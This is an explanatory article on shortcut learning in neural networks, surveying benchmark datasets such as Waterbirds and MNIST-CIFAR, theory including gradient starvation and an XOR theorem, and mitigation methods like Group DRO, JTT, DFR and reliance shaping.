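# Shortcut learning and disagreement between models: how spurious cues cause unwanted behaviour and how conflicting models can show what a user meant

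## What is a shortcut, and when can the training data not rule it out?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that fits a model's training data but relies on a cue its makers did not intend, and that fails when the cue stops predicting the right answer. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on. It then labels ordinary photographs of cows correctly but gets a cow on a beach wrong. Deep neural networks, the layered models behind most current image, sound and language systems, often learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many such cases under the name "shortcut learning". In one case, a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the picture. Pneumonia was more common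 at some hospitals than at others, so the network could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

Shortcut learning is also commonly called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic before German audiences in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to slight changes in the questioner's posture and expression when the taps reached the right number. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. A horse that could add and a horse that could read these cues would have performed equally well at an ordinary show, so Pfungst had to arrange trials in which they would behave differently.

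### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates the problem with a classifier meant to tell cows from camels. The labelled training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. At least two rules reproduce every label, one based on the animal and the other on the ground.

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | In the training data. Both rules answer "cow". | Not in the training data. Animal rule: "cow". Background rule: "camel". |
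| **Camel** | Not in the training data. Animal rule: "camel". Background rule: "cow". | In the training data. Both rules answer "camel". |

Both rules score 100% on the two kinds of picture in the training data, and they give opposite answers on the other two.

The rule the user wanted, here the animal rule, is the *intended concept*, and the background rule is the shortcut. The photographs and their labels don't determine which is which, because the labels are only numbers, such as 0 and 1, and a person who wanted to sort the pictures by landscape could have supplied the same pictures with the same numbers. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have firm expectations about it.

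The *source data* are the labelled examples used for training. The *target data* come from the setting where the model will be used, and they usually have no labels. A *mismatched input* is one on which the shortcut and the intended concept give different answers, such as a cow on sand. The correlation between cue and label is *complete* if the source data contain no mismatched inputs, because the shortcut and the intended concept then agree on every training example. It is *incomplete* if the source data contain a few mismatched inputs.

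Complete correlation is a clear instance of *underspecification*, where several rules fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a whole training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good scores on held-out data. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions and no grounds for preferring one. In the cow and camel case, Lee and colleagues point out that one extra label, on a photograph of a cow in the desert, would be enough to decide between the two rules.

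### Why held-out data from the same source cannot expose a shortcut

The usual way to fit a model is to look for the rule *f* with the smallest average error on the source data:

minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the n labelled examples, and ℓ measures how far the prediction f(xᵢ) is from the label yᵢ. This is *standard training*, or empirical risk minimisation. The formula contains no term for how the model reaches its answer, so the animal rule and the background rule both minimise it.

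Developers normally set aside a random part of the data before training and test the finished model on it. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that has learned the background rule, because a random split puts the same mixture of pictures in both parts. If q is the share of mismatched inputs in the source, then on held-out pictures a perfect animal rule scores 100% and a pure background rule scores 1 − q on average. With complete correlation q is zero, and the two scores are identical however many pictures the developers hold out. With q at 5% the background rule scores about 95%, and developers cannot tell from the score alone that all the errors fall on the same two kinds of picture.

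Lee and colleagues put this in general terms. Any two rules whose error rates on the source are at most some small number ε can disagree on at most a 2ε share of source inputs, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. No such limit applies to target inputs.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by starting with all possible decision rules and narrowing the set. Some rules fit the training examples. Of those, some also work on new examples from the same source, and the rest have overfitted. The rules that pass both tests include the intended rule and the shortcuts, and only data that differ systematically from the source can separate them. Their example is a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller, so the task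 could be solved using shape, position or the number of white pixels. A simple three-layer network scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, so it had learned position. A test set with randomised sizes would have ruled out counting pixels in the same way.

Collecting more pictures from the same source helps little, because they carry the same correlation. Pictures from a new source may carry it too. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that marks where a surgeon can safely cut during keyhole gallbladder removal. The data came from 289 operations at 136 institutions in 37 countries. In nearly all such footage, the cutting instruments are in the safe zone and the lamp points at it,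 because that is how surgeons operate. A model could therefore do well on any hospital's recordings by following the instruments or the light. To test the model, the researchers artificially brightened parts of the test images. When the extra light fell inside the predicted safe zone, on average 5% of the pixels the model had marked as dangerous changed to safe, although the anatomy was the same.

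### Waterbirds, with and without exceptions

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset, now a standard test, to study shortcuts under controlled conditions (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Waterbirds are seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, and all other species are landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each type is split evenly between land and water, so the background no longer predicts the label. The three sets hold 4,795, 1,199 and 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023).

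Lee and colleagues later made a harder version, Waterbirds-CC (short for "complete correlation"). They removed every mismatched image from the training set and left the evaluation data unchanged.

| Group | Waterbirds, training images | Waterbirds-CC, training images | Share of that type of bird in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,498 | 50% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0 | 50% |
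| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 50% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0 | 50% |

(Lee and colleagues print these counts with the two types of bird exchanged. Sagawa and colleagues identify the group of 56 as waterbirds on land, which fixes the order.)

Average accuracy is a poor guide on such data, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues applied standard training to ResNet-50, a widely used image network. It classified every training image correctly, but on test images its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average weights the four groups by their size in the training set, so a rule that ignored the bird would have scored 95%.

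A rule based only on the background would get all 240 mismatched training images wrong, so the data rule it out. But a network could still fit the data by using the background for most images and memorising the exceptions, and the results suggest that something like this happened. In a second run, the researchers put a much heavier penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting every image. Average test accuracy fell only to 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. An incomplete correlation can therefore cause much of the same harm as a complete one, even though the training data contain evidence against the shortcut.

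Waterbirds-CC removes that evidence. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, standard training reached 60.5% accuracy on average and 7.0% in the worst group. A rule that used only the background would score 50% on average and 0% in the worst group on an evenly split test set, so the network had learned something close to that rule.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that the Waterbirds dataset mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds. The errors are large enough to distort worst-group accuracy, so a difference of a few points between two methods may be partly due to them.

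### The chest drain

The best-known medical case concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined an existing network for CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then sorted the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was present, and the team scored the network on each group separately.

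Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network's overall AUC was 0.87, in line with published results for the task, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, the lower AUC for the rest had little effect on the overall figure. Yet the patients without a drain are the ones for whom an automatic reader would matter, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated.

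The comparison is between different patients rather than the same X-ray with and without a drain, so the gap may have more than one cause. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the network to do better on the drained cases partly because these were more numerous and had more reliable labels. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained their own classifier on CXR14, measuring 0.904 with a drain and 0.717 without. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested a newer model, pretrained on both X-rays and medical text, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. This smaller gap is hard to interpret because the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax came from another network, and three of the five images the researchers inspected by eye showed a drain that the label had missed.

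Unlike the sand under the camel, the drain can provide information that the rest of the image lacks. A photograph of a camel contains everything needed to recognise the camel, so a model can ignore the background without losing accuracy. A drain reflects a doctor's judgment, and the doctor may have known things that the X-ray does not show. A model that uses the drain can then score higher on source data than any model that uses only the lungs. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. They place the chest drain in the same class, whereas Lee and colleagues present it as a case of underspecification. The distinction matters in practice because a structural failure should give every model trained on the data the same defect,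 while underspecification allows equally good models to differ.

### Laughter and applause

An audio experiment from September 2026 is closer to the cow and camel table because the researchers controlled the correlation. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound: applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each kind they chose a second sound that often accompanies it in real recordings, such as laughter with applause or a woman's speech with running liquid. They then built a training set of unedited recordings in which every clip of the target sound also contained its companion and no other clip did. They tested each classifier twice, changing only the target clips, which contained the companion sound in one test and lacked it in the other.

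The score was the average of the share of target clips recognised and the share of other clips rejected, so a classifier that never reports the target gets 0.5.

| Target sound | Companion sound | Score with companion | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car | Man's speech | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Liquid | Woman's speech | 0.847 | 0.579 |
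| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 |

Only the liquid clips differed between the two tests, so they account for the entire drop for liquids. The share of them that the classifier recognised must have fallen by about 54 percentage points. A classifier trained on liquid clips without speech scored 0.829 on both tests, so the sound of the liquid was enough to solve the task.

Dogs were the exception. In training, a ticking clock predicted dogs as perfectly as speech predicted liquids, yet removing the clock made no significant difference. The labels allowed both shortcuts equally, but the classifier learned only the speech shortcut. The reason must lie outside the labels, for instance in how easily a network learns each sound.

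## Why do neural networks settle on the shortcut?

The way networks are trained partly explains preferences like the audio classifier's, which took the shortcut for liquids but not the one for dogs. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error fastest, rather than comparing all the rules that fit the data and picking one. This method is called *gradient descent*, or *stochastic* gradient descent when each step uses a small random batch of examples. A cue that lowers the error quickly shapes the network early. Once that cue has brought the error close to zero, little error remains to push the network towards any other cue.

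### Simplicity bias and the MNIST-CIFAR task

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules even when complicated ones fit equally well. This tendency, called *simplicity bias*, is often helpful. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained networks on 16-bit strings labelled by whether eight particular positions held an odd or even number of ones. The networks saw at most 8,000 of the 65,536 possible strings and then classified new strings perfectly, although they could have fitted the training data by memorising it. The same bias is harmful when the simplest rule that fits the data is a shortcut.

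*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured how strong the bias can be. Each input in its MNIST-CIFAR task joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always pairs a zero with a car, and the other always pairs a one with a truck, so either half alone is enough to work out the label.

After training four image networks on 50,000 such pictures, the researchers replaced the digit in each test picture with a randomly chosen one and left the photograph alone. The accuracy of all four networks fell to the level of guessing. When the researchers randomised the photographs and kept the digits, the networks' outputs hardly changed. The networks did not use the photographs when the digits were present, even though one of the four reached 95.4% accuracy on the car and truck task by itself.

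The bias can even lower accuracy on ordinary held-out data. In a synthetic dataset with 50 input values, Shah and colleagues made one value a simple cue that allowed at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 values was a more complicated cue that predicted the label perfectly. Small networks relied only on the simple cue and scored about 95% on new examples. When the researchers removed that cue, the same kinds of network reached 100%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and other settings did not help, and ensembles of several networks still relied on the simple cue.

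These experiments measure how simple a cue is by the number of straight pieces that a boundary between the classes needs. The simple cue needs one cut-off, while the complicated cues need six because the classes alternate in seven bands. This definition is hard to apply to real photographs, and Paren lists several alternatives, including how few parameters a model needs to learn the cue and how short a program can compute it. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because the field had no general definition of a feature. The MNIST-CIFAR result therefore shows that a network can ignore a good cue, but not how often this happens in practice.

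### Gradient starvation

One mechanism behind the bias is *gradient starvation*, in which a cue that the network learns quickly removes the error signal it would have used to learn other cues. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to features of different strength.

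A logistic regression with two cues is enough to see the effect. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let the easy cue be x₁ = 2y and let the hard cue be x₂ = 0.2y. Both determine the label, but the easy cue varies ten times as much. The model computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and turns it into a probability p for the correct label:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = 2w₁ + 0.2w₂

The quantity m is the *margin*, which measures how firmly the model favours the correct label. With the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p, and a learning rate of 0.1, each step adds 0.1 × 2(1 − p) to w₁ and 0.1 × 0.2(1 − p) to w₂. Both updates contain the factor 1 − p, the remaining error. Starting from zero weights gives these values:

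| Steps | Remaining error (1 − p) | Gradient on the hard cue's weight | Hard cue's weight | Hard cue's weight if trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.041 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.0051 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.30 | 6.5 |

After 1,000 steps, the gradient on the hard cue's weight is 200 times smaller than at the start, and the weight is less than a twentieth of what it would have been without the easy cue. When the two cues conflict, the model follows the easy one with 99.7% confidence. Longer training does not change this, because the easy cue's weight (w₁) stays ten times as large as the hard cue's (w₂).

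The outcome changes if the easy cue is wrong on a few training examples, say 5%. Once w₁ is large enough to fit the other 95%, these exceptions have large errors and keep pushing w₂ upwards. The gradient on w₂ then levels off at about 0.019 instead of falling towards zero. After roughly 6,000 steps, the hard cue outweighs the easy one and the model classifies every example correctly. So when the easy cue has exceptions, a model may rely on it only because training stopped too early, whereas if the cue is always right, this model keeps relying on it however long it trains.

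Pezeshki and colleagues proved a more general version for very wide networks, whose outputs are approximately a linear function of their weights. When two features overlap in the training examples, strengthening the stronger one lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. They illustrate this effect with two crescent-shaped groups of points, which their network separated with a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift opened a narrow straight gap between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor several standard changes to the method restored the curved boundary.

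Their larger experiment used Colored MNIST, in which the network must tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9. A quarter of the training labels are wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Its colour, red or green, predicts the label 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the part of the training data, but only 10% of the time in the test data. A network trained in the standard way scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test data, while one trained on grey digits scored 73.0% on the test data. Colour was both easier to learn than shape and a better predictor in the training data, so this result doesn't show which of the two made the network rely on it.

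### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied a cue's *predictivity* and *availability* separately. Predictivity is how often the cue gives the right label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract and use it.

Their synthetic examples contain two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the intended cue, and the sign of each number indicates the label. They set the predictivity of the intended cue at 90% and that of the shortcut no higher. They spread both numbers over 100 input values and multiplied the shortcut's contribution by a chosen factor to make it more available. Even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent, because it carries information. They therefore defined *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's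 reliance, on a scale from −1 to 1.

When both cues were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was much more available, they favoured it even though it was less predictive, and one network had a bias of 0.53. Bias was greater in deeper networks and in those with nonlinear units, such as ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise.

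Linear networks had little bias, unlike the logistic regression above, because the data were different. In the example without exceptions, both cues were perfect, and only their scale favoured one. Hermann and colleagues' cues are both imperfect, so one particular weighting fits the data best, and a linear model can reach it whatever the cues' scale. They proved that very wide linear networks have no availability bias by their measure and that ReLU networks do. When the cues are equally predictive, the bias in ReLU networks always favours the more available one. The proof relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias, but not a useful estimate of its size.

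In images, a feature's availability depends partly on its area. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. This may help explain why backgrounds so often become shortcuts. On Waterbirds images, the network relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. Accuracy for birds on mismatched backgrounds rose when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

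A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the label are harder to separate in a trained network than in a synthetic dataset. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability by how a network's outputs respond to changes in its weights, and found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the label increased. When the data contained several shortcuts, the measure could miss one that the network learned late.

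### A theorem about XOR

These results leave open whether a network with enough data to learn a complicated rule would learn it despite an easy cue. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) proves that in one case it would not. The inputs consist of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR) that requires knowing both values. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label except on a share λ of the examples. The other values are noise.

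The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and stochastic gradient descent trains both layers on fresh examples at every step. The theorem requires small starting weights, large batches and a wide enough hidden layer. It also requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the share of mismatched examples must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. Learning then goes through three stages:

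1. **Alignment.** Each hidden unit has an input weight on the shortcut and an output weight. At the start their signs agree only by chance. Within a very short time, training brings them into agreement in every unit.
2. **Rapid growth.** The shortcut weights now grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR pattern can also grow exponentially, but the initial push they receive is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this stage the network's answer matches the shortcut on almost all inputs.
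3. **Suppression.** This stage takes up most of the training. The network already fits the matched examples by a wide margin, so the shortcut weights grow more slowly, though they do not shrink. The wide margin also makes the gradient towards XOR exponentially small, much as the factor 1 − p did in the logistic regression.

As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on matched inputs and to 0% on mismatched ones. Without the shortcut, the same kind of network learns XOR with about this much training, so the shortcut must be preventing it here. The result does not establish whether the network would keep using the shortcut if it were trained for longer.

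The condition on λ matters most in the last stage. If λ stays fixed, the shortcut weights eventually grow too large for the mismatched examples, and the errors on those examples push the weights back down. In simulations with 100 input values and a large enough λ, several hidden units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps. These units formed a separate subnetwork, while others kept the shortcut.

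LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive a formula for the time at which XOR overtakes the shortcut, using a simplified model of one hidden unit. With an initial XOR weight s₀, the time, measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate, is

τ = log(√γ / s₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), where γ = log((1 − λ)/λ)

For s₀ = 0.01, this gives about 13 when 10% of the examples are mismatched, 59 when 1% are, and 404 when 0.1% are. As λ approaches zero, the time grows without limit. There is not yet a full proof for a whole network with a fixed λ.

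Earlier experiments by Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, fit this account. They trained small networks on artificial data with an intended cue and a spurious one. The networks took longer to learn the intended cue when the spurious cue was simpler or the correlation was stronger, and the delay rose sharply once the correlation passed a threshold. Yet with unlimited fresh examples, the networks eventually learned the intended cue perfectly, even when the two cues agreed 99% of the time. With a limited dataset, slower learning was associated with worse final performance. The networks also kept the spurious cue after learning the intended one.

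### When the intended cue is still inside the network

A network can contain information about the intended cue without using it to answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. They tested the networks on ordinary pictures and on birds against plain grey.

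| Match between bird and background in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched pictures of birds and backgrounds could recognise the birds once the background was removed. On ordinary pictures, the background influenced its output more than what it had learned about the birds.

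Kirichenko and colleagues also revisited the MNIST-CIFAR task, this time with untrained networks, and added easier versions that replaced the photograph with an item of clothing or another digit. With complete correlation, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three tasks. They then fitted a simple classifier to the values from the network's last convolutional layer, using labelled pictures in which the two halves were independent. This classifier recovered the intended label with high accuracy for the clothing and the second digit. When the correlation was 99% or 95%, it also recovered the label for the photographs, almost as accurately as if the shortcut had never been there.

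They conclude that the intended cue can be recovered if the correlation is incomplete, or if the two cues differ less in difficulty than MNIST digits and CIFAR photographs do. This is compatible with Shah and colleagues' finding, which concerned the network's answers when the correlation was complete. It also explains why retraining only the last layer can sometimes repair a model (see the next section).

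Several other results agree that the hard case is a complete correlation with a very easy shortcut:

- *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found that longer training on MNIST-CIFAR did not reduce reliance on the digit. It also found signs that the network lost other features that had been present in its random starting weights.
- Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained models in successive rounds, with later rounds forced to learn something new. The middle layers of the early models held much less information about CIFAR photographs than those of the later ones.

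Noise in the intended cue can also lead a network to rely on the shortcut. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) argue in *Freeze then Train* that standard training learns the intended features only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. A network may therefore encode the intended cue poorly if that cue is ambiguous in many training examples, even when the data includes examples where the two cues disagree.

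### How architecture and pretraining change which cue is easy

How available a cue is depends on the network. Paren compared small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with plain networks of fully connected layers. The task was again to decide whether certain bits of a string contained an odd or even number of ones, and longer strings made the rule harder to learn. The transformers handled wrong labels better, while the plain networks handled long strings better.

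Paren then put shortcuts in the data. Five short bit patterns each predicted the label 60% of the time, and one longer pattern predicted it perfectly. With 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network usually failed to use the perfect pattern once it was 10 bits or longer. A continuous supply of new examples helped the plain networks but often made the transformers worse. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

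The training procedure also affects the balance. In a separate experiment with a single 18-bit rule, Paren's transformer reached 75.7% accuracy after 10,000 steps on 8,000 examples, but did no better than chance after the same number of steps on 80,000 examples. After 100,000 steps on the larger dataset, it reached 100%. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that random noise in Colored MNIST images increased reliance on colour, while smaller batches reduced it.

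Pretraining changes which features a network can already extract when training on the task begins. Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which probably made the birds easier to recognise from the start. Their networks for the digit and clothing tasks were not pretrained, so a network can still learn the intended cue without pretraining. Pretraining does not remove the background's influence either. Hermann and colleagues found that changes to the background also altered how much ImageNet-pretrained networks relied on the bird.

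## Can a single model be trained not to use a shortcut?

Standard training gives every example the same weight, so a shortcut that fails on 5% of them adds little to the average error. Several remedies make those failures count for more. They use *groups*, which are combinations of label and cue, such as landbirds on land and landbirds on water.

### Giving mismatched examples more weight

*Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the average loss of the worst group instead of the average loss of all the data:

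minimise max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n_g examples in group g. Sagawa and colleagues found that training was more stable when each step used all the groups and increased the weight on any group whose loss stayed high. The method needs a group label for every training and validation example.

A large network can memorise the few mismatched examples, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves Group DRO with nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with early stopping or a heavy penalty on large weights. Under standard training, the same kind of penalty had greatly reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, because the mismatched examples hardly affected the average loss. Under Group DRO, those examples dominate the loss until the network finds a rule that fits them.

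*Just Train Twice* (JTT) replaces the group labels with a guess. It trains a deliberately weak first model, collects the set E of training examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a second model in which those examples count λ times:

minimise Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) for i outside E + λ Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) for i in E

If the first model relies on the background, most of its errors should be on pictures where the bird and background don't match. However, JTT works much better when developers use group labels to choose its settings. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, ran it on Waterbirds without any group labels and measured a worst-group accuracy of 71.2%, against 69.1% for standard training. The original JTT paper, which tuned the settings on validation data with group labels, reports 86.7%.

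*Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR) builds on Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that a network can recognise the birds while its answer still depends on the background. DFR refits only the trained network's last layer, using a small set with the same number of examples from each group. Only this set needs group labels, but the smallest group limits its size. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using examples that the network was not trained on.

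Some newer methods need less labelling. Gourabathina and colleagues' method gives more weight to held-out examples for which the network assigns a high probability to wrong answers, and uses them to learn a small correction to the network's output. It reached 90.1% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds without group labels. It still relies on the held-out data containing the kind of failure it is meant to correct.

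An incomplete list of groups can also do harm. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that any population divided into groups contains at least one group whose omission from Group DRO either makes standard training an optimal solution or allows a solution that is worse for that group than standard training. With two groups, for example, any model that does better than standard training on the listed group must do worse on the other, because standard training already finds the lowest average loss. Correcting a known shortcut can therefore increase the errors caused by one that nobody listed, though the theorem does not imply that every omission is harmful. The same risk applies to reward models, which score the outputs of language models.

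### What happens when there are no mismatched examples

With complete correlation, these methods have nothing to reweight. Each of them in effect chooses a weight wᵢ for every labelled example and minimises

Σ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

As in standard training, the animal rule and the background rule can both bring every loss term close to zero, however the terms are weighted. Two of the four groups are empty, so Group DRO compares only the other two, and both rules are perfect on those. JTT may collect blurred or unusual pictures among its errors, but not a cow on sand. DFR cannot build its balanced set from the source data.

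Lee and colleagues tested this on the MNIST-CIFAR task, treating the photograph as the intended cue and the digit as the shortcut. They varied the share of training pictures in which the two halves were paired independently. When that share was zero, standard training, Group DRO and JTT all scored no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy improved as the researchers added mismatched pictures.

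They also tested the three methods on Waterbirds-CC and on versions of CelebA and MultiNLI from which they had removed the mismatched examples. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Shortcut | Guessing | Standard training | JTT | Group DRO |
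|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Background | 50.0 | 7.0 | 26.5 | 47.1 |
| CelebA: mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 50.0 | 57.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 |
| CelebA: "attractive" | Smile | 50.0 | 41.1 | 59.8 | 61.3 |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 33.3 | 22.8 | 40.5 | 39.8 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC from 7.0% to 47.1%, which is still slightly below chance. Its average accuracy was lower than that of standard training, 55.6% against 60.5%, so the network had probably become less consistent in following the background without getting better at recognising birds. The gains in the last two rows are more substantial. They cannot come from mismatched examples, because there were none, but may reflect differences in regularisation or in how long the models trained.

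### Penalising a named shortcut

A person who knows what the shortcut is can tell the network to ignore it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, did this in November 2026 with a method they call *reliance shaping*. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = task loss + λ × average of (∇s(z) · v)²

Here z is the network's internal representation of a picture, a list of 384 numbers, and s(z) is the network's score for a class, computed from z. The vector v is the direction in which z moves when the background changes from land to water. The penalty is zero if a small move in that direction leaves the score unchanged. Other versions of the penalty are based on larger changes to z, such as swapping its background component with that of another picture.

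To find v, the researchers pasted 64 birds onto both backgrounds, subtracted each bird's representation on land from its representation on water, and averaged the differences. This step used no bird labels. But half of the 128 pictures were mismatched, and the pictures in each pair differed only in the background, which the network was supposed to ignore.

They then trained DINOv2, a pretrained image network, on 2,066 birds whose backgrounds always matched. Standard training reached 51.6% accuracy in the worst group, while training with the penalties reached between 93% and 97.7%. Both used the same labels, so the improvement came from the penalty and the pairs it relied on.

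When the pretrained layers were frozen, how v was estimated mattered more than the exact form of the penalty. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% when v was the average difference, but about 80% when v was taken from a classifier trained to detect the background. The best direction for detecting a cue is not always the direction in which the cue changes the representation.

Training against an internal representation can also change that representation. Fel and colleagues found that the background could escape detection in three ways:

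- **It moved.** When the researchers kept v fixed, the network learned to represent the background in another direction, where the penalty had no effect. They dealt with this by recomputing v from the same pairs during training. Doing so every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.
- **It disappeared.** Some versions of the penalty multiply the network's sensitivity to the background by the strength of the background signal in z. The network can then reduce the penalty by removing the signal. This does not hurt the classification of birds, but it leaves nothing for a monitor to read.
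- **It became nonlinear.** This happened with older methods that erase a cue from a layer, which the researchers included for comparison. After one of them equalised the average representations of land and water, a linear detector scored an AUC of only 0.59 on that layer. A nonlinear detector scored above 0.98, and two layers later linear detectors could read the background again.

A low penalty is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped using the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy is a more direct test, but it requires labelled mismatched pictures.

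Fel and colleagues also applied the method to chest drains. They trained on 1,152 X-rays, half showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and half showing neither. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with standard training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. A penalty based on annotated drains closed most of this gap. The researchers then replaced the annotations with ratings from a language model. Based on what activated each of 120 of the network's internal features, it rated how likely the feature was to be a misleading cue. It flagged drains as well as heart-monitor leads, text markers and image borders. Several penalties based on these features matched or exceeded the result for balanced training.

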